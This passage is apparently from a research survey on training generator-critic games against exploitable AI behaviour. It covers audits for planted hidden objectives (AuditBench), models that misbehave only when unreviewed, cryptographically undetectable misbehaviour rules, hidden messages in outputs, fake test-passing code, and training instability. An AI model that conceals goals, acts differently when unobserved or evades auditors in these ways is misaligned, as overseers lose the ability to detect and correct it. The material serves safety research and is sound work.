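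Current language models can find such patterns without special training. In the procedure from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one language model compares two models' answers pair by pair and condenses the differences into at most ten hypotheses. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that simple methods like this one are competitive with a method built on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into interpretable features.

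All these methods need a second collection to compare against. OpenAI got one by disguising the same task in two ways. A developer could also use an earlier model, but if that model has the same habit, the comparison won't reveal it.

### Auditors who look for a planted aim

Marks and colleagues made the search adversarial in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and then to conceal it. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People who have learned the objective can't repeat the test, so AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of people and many planted objectives instead of one.

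Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some are harmless, such as growing more excitable as a conversation goes on. Others resemble a side objective, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, and it made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

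| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its instructions | 35.5% |
| Also see many continuations of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Also see many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Also see many replies whose opening words it did not choose | 51.6% |
| Also read summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Also push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

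The tools in the three best rows used an auxiliary model to write a large and varied batch of inputs. Without it, the same tools did no better than plain chat. Tools that read or altered the network's internals never beat the best prompting tools, so this investigator gained more from asking many varied questions than from access to the internals.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. The investigator uncovered the planted behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on average when models had learned it from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The rate was 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger kind, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The investigator often had the evidence and failed to use it. In one case, the planted behaviour was writing fake solutions that pass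 known tests, and a tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator would probably do better. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually. A critic has an advantage over the investigator because it learns every round whether its classifier caught the answer, while the investigator had to guess without feedback. Even a 22% success rate per attempt could be enough for a critic that gets thousands of attempts and learns from the ones that work.

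Auditors can't find some behaviours by questioning a model, because the behaviours appear only in circumstances the auditors have not guessed. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. Under that condition, one model stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks drew out the misbehaviour no more often from these models than from control models without it.

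Kane and Jiao therefore let the searcher train the model as well as question it. They briefly trained it on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small fraction of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts learns to show it everywhere, while a model without it has too few free parameters to learn it. With 5% of the parameters free, all five models learned their own hidden behaviour faster than their controls did. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviour.

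The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, and training 5% of its parameters produced 64% as much pretence as unrestricted training did. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large earlier search had failed to find in the model.

The method requires the searcher to suspect roughly the right behaviour and to have another model or behaviour for comparison. Changing too many or too few parameters erases the difference. Kane and colleagues did not test the method against others in a realistic audit, and they chose the seven AuditBench models partly because those models showed their behaviour clearly. The result suggests that a critic in the game that only writes prompts and reads answers could mistake a generator that misbehaves on rare inputs for an honest one. A critic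 that retrained a copy of the generator to test each suspicion would detect more, but it would need much more compute per round.

### Patterns that no efficient test can find

Better searchers will not remove every limit on detection. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have a rule for when to misbehave that no efficient algorithm predicts noticeably better than guessing. The proof does not show whether ordinary training would ever produce such a rule, which is an empirical question.

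This limit affects the two formulations of exploitable search differently. It is close to decisive for the one in which the model uses its choices to send information, because a message can look like random choice to every efficient test and still be readable by someone with the right key. Repeated sampling on one input would catch the keyed generator discussed earlier, but it is not guaranteed to catch every scheme. A game with a realistic critic therefore cannot certify that the model's choices carry little information.

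A secret reward is different because the model gains only if its answers serve the reward. Suppose the reward is for using a certain weak software package, and anyone can efficiently check whether a program uses it. That check is also an efficient test of whether the generator's answers differ from random choice. If random choice would use the package in 12.5% of programs and the generator uses it in 50%, a couple of dozen answers will expose the difference. So answers that pass every efficient test cannot serve an efficiently checkable reward much better than random choice does. Hiding which requests get the weak package would not help the model, as long as the developer cares about how many programs use it in total.

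No efficient critic can confirm that the channel is closed, so a developer has to target the secret reward directly, as Pfau and Irving's game does.

The argument does not cover harms that only a key-holder could recognise, such as a flaw that looks sound to everyone else. It also shows only that a revealing test exists, and the critic still has to find it. AuditBench suggests that finding the test is the harder part in practice. The behaviours planted in its 56 models were not cryptographically hidden, yet an investigator who could chat with the model and make ten guesses missed them about two times in three.

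## Instability when two models are trained against each other

A critic that learns from every round should find more than a fixed investigator does, but its learning also changes the generator's task. The equilibrium proofs do not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and the standard training method moves away from the equilibrium even in the smallest version of the game.

### How gradient steps circle an equilibrium

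Suppose a request has only two good answers, A and B. The generator gives A with probability ½ + y. The critic uses a classifier that accepts only A with probability ½ + x, and otherwise one that accepts only B. The generator's win rate is then

½ + 2xy,

and the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. The constants affect only the speed of learning, so the game comes down to the function f = xy, which the critic lowers and the generator raises.

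Gradient training moves each player a short step in the direction that currently improves its result. The slope of f along x is y, and the slope along y is x. If both players move at once with a step size of 0.1, then

x_new = x − 0.1y and y_new = y + 0.1x.

Squaring and adding these cancels the xy terms and gives x_new² + y_new² = 1.01 × (x² + y²). Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, and 100 steps multiply it by about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. With a step size of 0.01, the equivalent 1,000 steps still leave the players 5% further from the equilibrium than they started.

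The two models' strategies cycle. When the generator favours A, the critic shifts towards accepting only B. The generator then moves to B, the critic goes back to accepting A, and the generator follows. One cycle takes about 63 steps at a step size of 0.1. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far the spiral can grow but doesn't stop the cycling. A generator that starts at 80% A, against a critic that starts at even odds, reaches 100% A after roughly 125 steps and later reaches 100% B.

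Taking turns helps a little. If the generator responds to the critic's new position instead of its old one, x² + y² − 0.1xy stays exactly constant, so the players go round the same loop indefinitely and get no closer to the equilibrium.

### Why average play can settle when the latest play does not

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that a large family of learning rules normally cycles. Each player keeps a running total of what each move would have earned, and plays the mixture of moves that maximises this total minus a penalty on lopsided mixtures. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every move some probability, players starting from almost any point return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. The proof uses continuous time, in which steps are infinitely small.

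The proof represents the players by the differences between their moves' running totals. In that space, a set of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, so it can't shrink to a point. A second quantity stays constant along each path, as distance from the centre does for f = xy, and this stops the mixtures from settling.

The players abandon moves that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest. The dynamics converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium, and each player always makes the same move in it. In Pfau and Irving's game, the equilibrium spreads the generator's play over n good answers, so a generator that learned this way would stop giving bad answers but keep cycling among the good ones.

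Under the same rules, the players' average mixtures still approach an equilibrium. A player's regret is the difference, per unit of time, between what its best fixed move would have earned and what it did earn. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret falls in proportion to 1/t, whatever the opponent does. With four moves and an entropy penalty, it is at most (ln 4)/t, or 0.014 at t = 100. If both players have low regret in a zero-sum game, their average mixtures must be close to an equilibrium. If the generator's average mixture had a large weakness, one fixed classifier would have earned the critic much more than it got, and the critic's regret would be high.

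In the f = xy example, the players' position after 100 steps is 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as the start, but the average of their positions is only 0.26 times as far. With a fixed step size, the spiral becomes so wide after 1,000 steps that even the average is 1.4 times as far from the equilibrium as the start. This is why the step-by-step versions of the guarantee require steps that shrink over time.

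The difference matters for exploitable search because a developer releases one model, usually the latest. If that model comes from a point in the cycle where the generator gives A 95% of the time, users will get A that often, even if the generator's answers were balanced on average over the whole training run.

### Harder games for neural networks

In the two-answer game, each player's win rate is a linear function of its own probabilities. Real players are neural networks that adjust their weights, and the win rate is an irregular function of those weights, with many peaks and valleys.

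Such games may have no equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example of two players who pick numbers x and y between 0 and 1. The first wants (x − y)² to be small, and the second wants it to be large. The first player does best by matching the second, who can then always do better by moving away. Deciding whether a game of this general kind has even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard.

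Daskalakis and his co-authors study local equilibria, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving less than δ. These always exist if δ is below √(2ε/L), where L measures how quickly the slopes of the objective function change. However, finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems, which include finding Nash equilibria in general games, always have a solution, but nobody has found an efficient algorithm for them. A method that uses only the function's values and slopes, as gradient training does, can need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Finding an approximate local minimum, with no opposing player, takes a number of queries proportional to L/ε, or on the order of 1,000 if L is 10 and ε is 0.01.

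The 2020 proof relied on constraints that made one player's options depend on the other's choice, so it did not clearly apply to a generator and a critic with separate weights, which have no such constraint. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) closed this gap in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* by proving that the problem is just as hard when each player chooses independently from its own range. They connect this hardness to cycling. Minimisation has a measure of progress, a quantity that every good step lowers, but a two-player game does not.

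These worst-case results imply that no efficient method works for every game of this kind, assuming PPAD problems are hard, but they do not show that the generator's game is one of the hard ones. Image generators trained against adversaries have produced useful results even though the same theory applies to them.

A local equilibrium could also be useless. Suppose the generator's probability of giving A is the logistic function of a single weight, and it gives A 99.9% of the time while the critic always accepts only B. The generator loses 99.9% of rounds, but the slope of its win rate with respect to the weight is only 0.999 × 0.001, or just under 0.001. Gradient training with a tolerance of 0.001 can therefore stop there.

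### Remedies and what they cost

The table applies several remedies to f = xy, with a step size of 0.1 and a starting distance of 1 from the equilibrium.

| Method | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players move at once | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | about 1 |
| Both move at once, average of all positions | 0.26 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.61 |
| Both move at once, with a penalty for leaving the equilibrium | 0.01 |

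Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. To play the average strategy, a developer has to save snapshots of the generator during training and pick one at random for each request. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 snapshots take 1.6 terabytes. Storing them is cheap, but keeping them all ready to answer requests takes 100 times the memory of one model. Training a single model to imitate the mixture avoids the extra memory but requires another training run, and that model has to learn the right probabilities.

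An option that takes less compute is to keep old critics and, in each round, train the generator against one chosen at random from the old and new ones. A generator that has moved from behavior A to behavior B is then still trained against critics that penalize B. Each round uses only one critic, so the amount of compute barely changes. The drawback is that many rounds use critics that penalize behaviors the generator no longer shows.

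Extragradient and optimistic updates both adjust each model's step for its opponent's expected next move. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original position. The optimistic method steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which assumes that the gradient will change by the same amount again.

With language models, the extragradient method roughly doubles the work, because the trial models must generate new answers to estimate the gradients at the trial position. The optimistic method needs no extra answers, but it stores a previous gradient as large as the model itself and makes each update noisier. If successive gradient estimates have independent errors, combining them gives five times the variance of a single estimate, although the next step cancels much of the extra noise. The language-model experiments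 described below use neither method.

The last row of the table adds a penalty for leaving a reference policy, 0.25x² for the critic and 0.25y² for the generator, which turns the outward spiral into a fast inward one. This penalty changes the game's payoffs because it enters them at every step. Mertikopoulos and his co-authors found cycling whichever penalty the players used, but the penalty in their rule stays the same size while the running totals can grow, so it never changes the payoffs.

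Changing the payoffs also changes where the players settle, which is now somewhere between the equilibrium and the reference. The table doesn't show this shift because its reference is the equilibrium itself. Suppose instead that the generator's reference is an earlier model that gives A 90% of the time, and the critic's reference is an even split. With the same penalties, the generator settles at giving A 58% of the time. With penalties twice as strong, it settles at 70%. Stronger penalties therefore make training steadier but also preserve more of the earlier model's preference for A, which the game is meant to remove.

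A developer can reduce this bias by periodically replacing both references with the current models. In the example, each replacement cuts the distance from the equilibrium to 45% of what it was, and after five the generator is within one percentage point of an even split. But the penalty is usually also meant to keep the model's language and general abilities close to those of the original, and a moving reference does this less well. Computing the penalty requires only one pass of the reference model over each answer and enough memory to hold that model.

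Making one player learn faster does not stabilize training on its own. For f = xy, the players spiral outward at a rate that depends on the product of their step sizes, so steps of 1 and 0.01 diverge as fast as two steps of 0.1. Training the critic fully before each generator update does help. If the generator gives A 80% of the time, a fully trained critic accepts only B, and the generator reaches an even split in six steps. It then stays between 45% and 55% A, or closer to even with smaller steps.

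The method takes more compute because the critic needs many updates, for example 20, for each generator update. It is also slow when there are many good answers, because the critic's best reply singles out one neglected answer at a time.

### A neural adversary for robust training, 2021

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig's *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) was an early attempt to train two models against each other in language processing. The adversary was a small language model that gave each training example a probability, whereas group DRO uses a list of weights. The classifier gave more weight to examples the adversary made more likely, and both networks updated at the same time.

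Michel and his co-authors first tested the method on a toy problem, with 10,000 points in two groups of very unequal size. The plain zero-sum game "systematically diverges", and the classifier performed no better than chance. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Version | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worse group |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 84.7% ± 0.1 | 49.8% ± 0.1 |
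| Plain zero-sum game | 50.0% ± 0.1 | 49.9% ± 0.1 |
| With a KL constraint on the adversary | 76.6% ± 9.9 | 58.4% ± 9.3 |
| With a KL penalty and a changed objective | 77.0% ± 0.4 | 64.3% ± 1.3 |

The KL constraint prevented collapse, but results still varied a lot between runs. Changing the objective made them consistent. The new objective trains the adversary on real examples, much like an ordinary language model, but gives more weight to those the classifier gets wrong. This avoids the very noisy gradients of the original objective. Starting the adversary from a model of the real data also helped, as did training it with plain gradient descent instead of the more elaborate optimiser used for the classifier.

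After this change, the two players no longer have exactly opposite goals, so training would not reach an equilibrium of the original game even if it converged perfectly. Michel and colleagues did not measure how far their result was from such an equilibrium, and they point out that no theory guarantees convergence.

One practical way to choose a model from the run is to take the snapshot that does best against all the saved adversaries. One test used a film-review task with the word "so" put in front of 95% of negative training reviews and 5% of positive ones, which made it a misleading clue. The chosen snapshot had 31% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 0% for the snapshot with the best average accuracy and 51% for one chosen using the true groups. The full comparison requires storing every classifier and every adversary. A version that keeps only two classifiers, plus the weights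 each adversary gave to the validation examples, did equally well at 32%.

On test data, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 2% to 35% (with a standard deviation of 9 points over five runs), but average accuracy fell from 95% to 84%. Group DRO, which trains with known groups, reached 68% worst-group accuracy.

### Provers and verifiers, 2024

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier scored how convincing each solution was. The prover earned reward for convincing solutions, which had to be correct when it played a helpful role and wrong when it played a sneaky one.

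Each long round began by training the verifier on a balanced mixture of solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trained against the frozen verifier, with a small KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. Both models went back to their starting weights at the beginning of each round, and only the mixture of solutions carried over. This is a strong form of the remedy of training against past opponents, and the resets keep either network from inheriting damage from an earlier round.

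The relative size of the prover and verifier affected training. Results were similar when the verifier had between 0.1% and about 1.6% of the prover's pretraining compute. At 0.01%, training became unstable and produced weak provers. At equal size, the verifier stopped becoming more robust between rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily imitate the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues add that poor settings could explain both failures.

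If this pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for Pfau and Irving's game, where a critic much weaker than the generator could rarely write a comparable alternative.

The form of the reward also changed the dynamics. The version that worked best prioritised being convincing over playing the assigned role. When another version gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit the role, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and his co-authors suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into different writing styles, and the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

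"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, but it measures something close to exploitability. After each round, it trains new sneaky provers against the frozen verifier and counts the steps until one fools it. From the second round on, no attack fooled the verifiers with 1% of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Some attacks could still fool those with 0.1% until the fifth round. The tests covered three kinds of reward for the attacker, so they don't show resistance to every possible attack.

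### A critic that names one error, 2025

In Wu and colleagues' *RLAC* (2025), the critic reads the generator's answer and names one likely error in it, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. The critic wins the round if an outside checker confirms the error, and otherwise the generator wins. The two models alternate updates by DPO, each with its own reference model. For biographies, the generator wrote ten answers per request, and the critic proposed four errors per answer.

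In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B fell from 65.3% to 64.1% while the critic was still learning to spot errors, then rose to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 5.7 times as many checks. The researchers also had to stop the critic from winning by misquoting the biography, so the checker first confirms that the claim appears there.

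When the critic was frozen, the generator learned to exploit it. In code generation, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests had become small variations on earlier ones. On one standard coding benchmark, the generator's pass rate rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the learning one.

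In the biography task, the percentage of correct facts can hide this problem. When the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, was trained against a frozen critic, 82.5% of its facts were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a learning critic. But it reached that percentage by writing less. It stated 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the generator trained against a learning critic stated 21.6.

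A reliable checker was essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. Their derivation assumes that the critic finds the worst error in every answer once training converges. They report how quality changed over the rounds but do not measure how close the generator and critic came to an equilibrium.

### One model playing both sides, 2025

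Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a single model for both roles in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request to try to draw out a harmful reply or a needless refusal, and then it answers the request as the defender. It reasons privately before writing in both roles. A separate judge model sets the rewards, and each update trains the shared weights on both roles.

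Three measures kept training stable. The first was a KL penalty towards a reference model. The second was rescaling rewards separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical for training one set of weights on opposite rewards. The third was mixing in ordinary training on the original model's own replies, because the game alone made the model less useful in general. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B.

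| Training | Harmful replies to disguised requests | Win rate against GPT-4o on general tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 9.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary training | 12.2% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary training | 8.0% | 38.1% |

Ordinary training restored the model's usefulness but reversed some of the safety gain. Self-play took 44–48% more time than training the defender alone because the model also had to write the attacks, but it needed no extra memory. The two methods took about the same time when both included ordinary training.

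Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe reply to every possible attack. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns zero reward, and it covers the zero-sum game without the extra reward terms used in training. The theorem does not establish whether training reaches the equilibrium, and later tests suggest that it did not. Two automated single-message attacks still succeeded against the trained 14-billion-parameter model about 11% of the time, down from 22% and 17%. A multi-message attack, which lies outside the game, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Different judges scored these tests, so some of the remaining failures could be disagreements between judges.

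### What carries over to a game that needs randomness

The model being improved in these systems does not need to randomize, because a correct biography is correct whatever the critic looks for and a safe reply is safe against any attack. The generator in Pfau and Irving's game has no answer that works against every critic, so it must randomize or a critic that can predict its choice will beat it. Cycling is therefore a more direct threat to it, and stable training in the other systems is only weak evidence that its training would be stable.

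The attacker in self-play is a closer parallel, since a defender that adapts will learn to block any tactic the attacker overuses. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used one of 35 listed tactics. In self-play no tactic exceeded 30%, and the attacks were as varied as an even spread over 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. Variety also stayed high throughout training, which is encouraging because an attacker that cycled through tactics one at a time would have shown little variety at any given moment. But nobody checked whether the attacker used its tactics with the right probabilities, and 4.6 tactics is few compared with the choices open to a generator that writes code.

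A developer could check the probabilities by adapting the test that Kirchner et al. used. The developer freezes the generator, trains a new critic against it and compares the generator's win rate with the value of the game. In the two-answer game, a generator that gives A 58% of the time wins only 42% of rounds against a well-trained new critic, compared with 50% at equilibrium. Testing against saved critics, as Michel et al. did with saved adversaries, takes much less compute but can miss weaknesses that no earlier critic targeted. Either test has to cover several snapshots of the generator, because a cycling generator passes through an even split twice per cycle and would look balanced if tested at one of those points.

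## Weak training signals, repetitive outputs and players that hold back

Training can fail even when the players do not cycle, because a win-or-lose reward may provide almost no information. If there are a million good answers, a generator that plays the basic game perfectly still loses 999,999 rounds in a million, so each player gets the same reward in almost every round.

### How little a round teaches

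Reinforcement learning for language models often compares a group of answers to the same request. Answers that score above the group's average become more probable, and the rest become less probable. If every answer in the group is identical, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) points this out for GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind. The model also learns nothing when the answers differ but all of them lose.

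Suppose the generator writes 16 answers against a hidden classifier that accepts only one of the possible good answers. If there are four good answers, the group contains both a win and a loss about 99% of the time. If there are a million, the chance is about 16 in a million, and the developer has to run about 62,500 groups to get one that is useful for training.

A classifier defined by a short prompt accepts many answers at once, which mostly solves this problem. If the prompt asks for an input check and half of the generator's programs have one, only one group of 16 in about 33,000 is all wins or all losses. What remains hard is noticing a modest imbalance. Suppose a balanced generator would include some property in 50% of its answers and the actual generator includes it in 55%. A standard test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real imbalance of this size 80% of the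 time needs

(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 answers.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and reflect the two error rates. The gap is squared in the denominator, so detecting an imbalance of 51% against 50% takes about 19,600 answers.

A critic that tests many properties needs a stricter threshold, and the simplest correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of properties.

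| Properties tested | Answers needed if every test reuses them | Rounds needed if each round tests one property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 190,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 2.4 million |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 4 billion |

The middle column grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of properties, so a million properties take only about five times as many answers as one. The right-hand column is closer to the game as Pfau and Irving describe it, because their critic commits to one classifier per round. A developer could get most of the benefit of the middle column by storing the generator's recent answers and scoring them later against many prompts. The generator still wouldn't see any prompt before it answered. The base model would have to read each stored answer once per prompt, a total of 2.4 million readings for 1,000 prompts, but reading a text takes much less computation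 than writing one.

These figures assume that the imbalance is in the same direction on every request and that the developer knows the balanced rate is 50%. If a generator favours a weak package only for banks, the test needs about 780 answers to requests from banks to be reliable, and the critic has to think of testing those requests separately. If the developer estimates the balanced rate from another model's answers, each model has to supply nearly 1,600 answers.

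### What a round costs

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs one answer and one reward score per attempt. A round of the game adds the critic's prompt and two readings by the base model to classify the answer. If the classifier flags the answer, the round also adds a rival answer, which needs two readings and a reward score. If answers are 1,000 tokens long, prompts are ten tokens long, and the classifier flags half of the answers, an average round takes about 1,510 generated tokens, one and a half reward scores and three readings. If the critic makes eight attempts at each rival answer, the round takes about 5,010 tokens and five scores. The developer also has to update a second model.

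Extra scores take little compute when the reward comes from running a program against tests, but research advice usually has to be judged by another model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids judge models in its benchmark of tasks with many correct answers, because a judge makes every answer more expensive to score and makes the result depend on the judge. The benchmark instead uses tasks, such as colouring a graph, in which a program can both check an answer and identify which solution it is. Most of the tasks that motivated the game have no such program.

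### Errors in judging "similar reward"

The critic wins a round only if its rival scores about as well as the generator's answer, so errors in the scores change who wins. Suppose the rules let a rival score up to 0.05 less, and each score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two kinds of mistake follow:

- **False wins for the critic.** A rival that is really 0.2 worse passes the test about 14% of the time. If the critic can write eight such rivals and submit the one with the highest score, it passes about 47% of the time.
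- **False wins for the generator.** A rival that is exactly as good as the generator's answer fails the test about 36% of the time.

If the critic wins when it should have lost, the generator's output gets worse. For example, if programs without an input check score worse but the critic wins by offering them, the generator still learns to leave the check out. A false win for the generator lets it keep a habit that the critic has correctly identified and can replace, which leaves room for misuse.

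Changing the margin reduces one error but increases the other. To pass equally good rivals 95% of the time, the developer has to widen the margin from 0.05 to about 0.23, and the generator can then give up that much visible reward at equilibrium. Scoring each answer 16 times and averaging the scores reduces the necessary margin to about 0.06, but requires 16 times as much scoring. The developer should also score the critic's chosen rival afresh, because picking the best of eight noisy scores favours answers whose scores were inflated by chance.

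Human raters seem to prefer typical answers, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove a consistent bias like this. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested for it on 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that human raters had marked as equally correct. The paper measured how typical each answer was by its probability under a base model, then checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The fitted weight on typicality, which would be zero if raters had no preference, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

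A reward model trained on such ratings would favour common answers. Suppose the generator always uses a popular software package that has a weakness, and the critic offers an equally correct program that uses an obscure but sound package. The reward model may score the critic's program below the margin, so the generator keeps using the weak package. Conversely, a critic that offers the popular version against an unusual answer would have an advantage.

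The generator can also gain from answers that the reward model overrates, and so can the critic when it writes rival answers. The game is therefore more likely than ordinary training to exploit the reward model's errors. UK AISI warns that a capable misaligned model could learn a reward model's blind spots and produce work that looks helpful to a rater but contains hidden messages.

### Training that narrows a model's answers

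The game requires a generator to spread its choices, but standard language-model training tends to concentrate them. When several answers earn the same reward, reinforcement learning strengthens whichever ones the model produces, so it produces them more often. In a simplified model, d'Aliberti and colleagues show that a solution gets less reinforcement as it becomes rarer, which makes this narrowing hard to reverse. For example, a good answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 sampled answers.

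After reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter model's correct answers became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three algorithms on five kinds of task. On the Python tasks, the number of problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 out of 128 to as few as 22.

Larger commercial models already gave repetitive answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got every answer right, but averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem. More attempts barely helped. On the Python tasks, 512 attempts at a problem produced only one to four of several hundred solutions.

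Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied how a model's solutions lose variety during training. They used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so a program can list every solution. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The model from late in training could still complete solutions of the neglected types when given just the first number and operation, succeeding 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without help.

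That is fairly good news for the game, because a critic would only have to get the generator to start different solutions. Blending some of the model's later layers with those of an early version raised the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing accuracy.

Reinforcement learning is not always the main cause of repetitive outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training and measured how much 16 answers to the same request differed in meaning. One version lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning on example answers from only two teacher models. It lost 4 more points in preference training and regained 4 points during reinforcement learning. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety.

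Their measure compares the meaning of whole answers, including wrong ones, while d'Aliberti and colleagues count distinct correct solutions, which probably explains part of the disagreement. On grade-school mathematics, where one method tends to dominate, reinforcement learning did reduce the variety of the other Olmo 3 version's answers, by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety.

The typicality bias in human ratings can also narrow a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues show that under the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, a weight of α on typicality raises the reference model's probabilities for equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the power is 6, so two equally good answers that the reference model gave 60% and 40% of the time move to about 92% and 8%.

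The generator can lose the balanced mixture under a weak KL penalty, even when the win-or-lose reward is unbiased. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training will then prefer any model with a slightly higher success rate, however far it has moved from the reference. Suppose one model succeeds 99% of the time with a KL divergence of 5, and a more varied one succeeds 95% of the time with a divergence of 1. The varied model has the higher total if β, the weight on the penalty, is above 0.01, and the narrow one does if β is below 0.01. A strong penalty also loses the balanced mixture, because it pulls the generator back to its old preferences.

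Narrowing is not inevitable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same survey question agree. For three of four models, two answers from the same model agreed 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four models were close to the human rate. The paper also proves that a model's probability of agreement differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model. A generator can evidently learn how varied its answers should be from examples with the right variety, but for most tasks the developer has no such examples.

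Replay may supply some of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one verified example of each distinct solution the model had found and trained on all of them equally, however often the model had found each one. This raised both accuracy and variety across three model sizes. *EliteReplay* (2026) reports a similar gain from an archive of past solutions, with 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question against 6.2 for the comparison method.

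Pfau and Irving's game already produces suitable examples, because every rival answer that wins a round is a good one the generator neglected. Training the generator on those answers would give it a much stronger signal than losing a round does. It would also let the critic write part of the generator's training data, which is dangerous if the critic shares the generator's aims.

### Models that can describe odds but not follow them

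The generator needs roughly the right probabilities as well as variety. Foster's results with letters and matching pennies suggested that models get these probabilities wrong, and larger tests support this.

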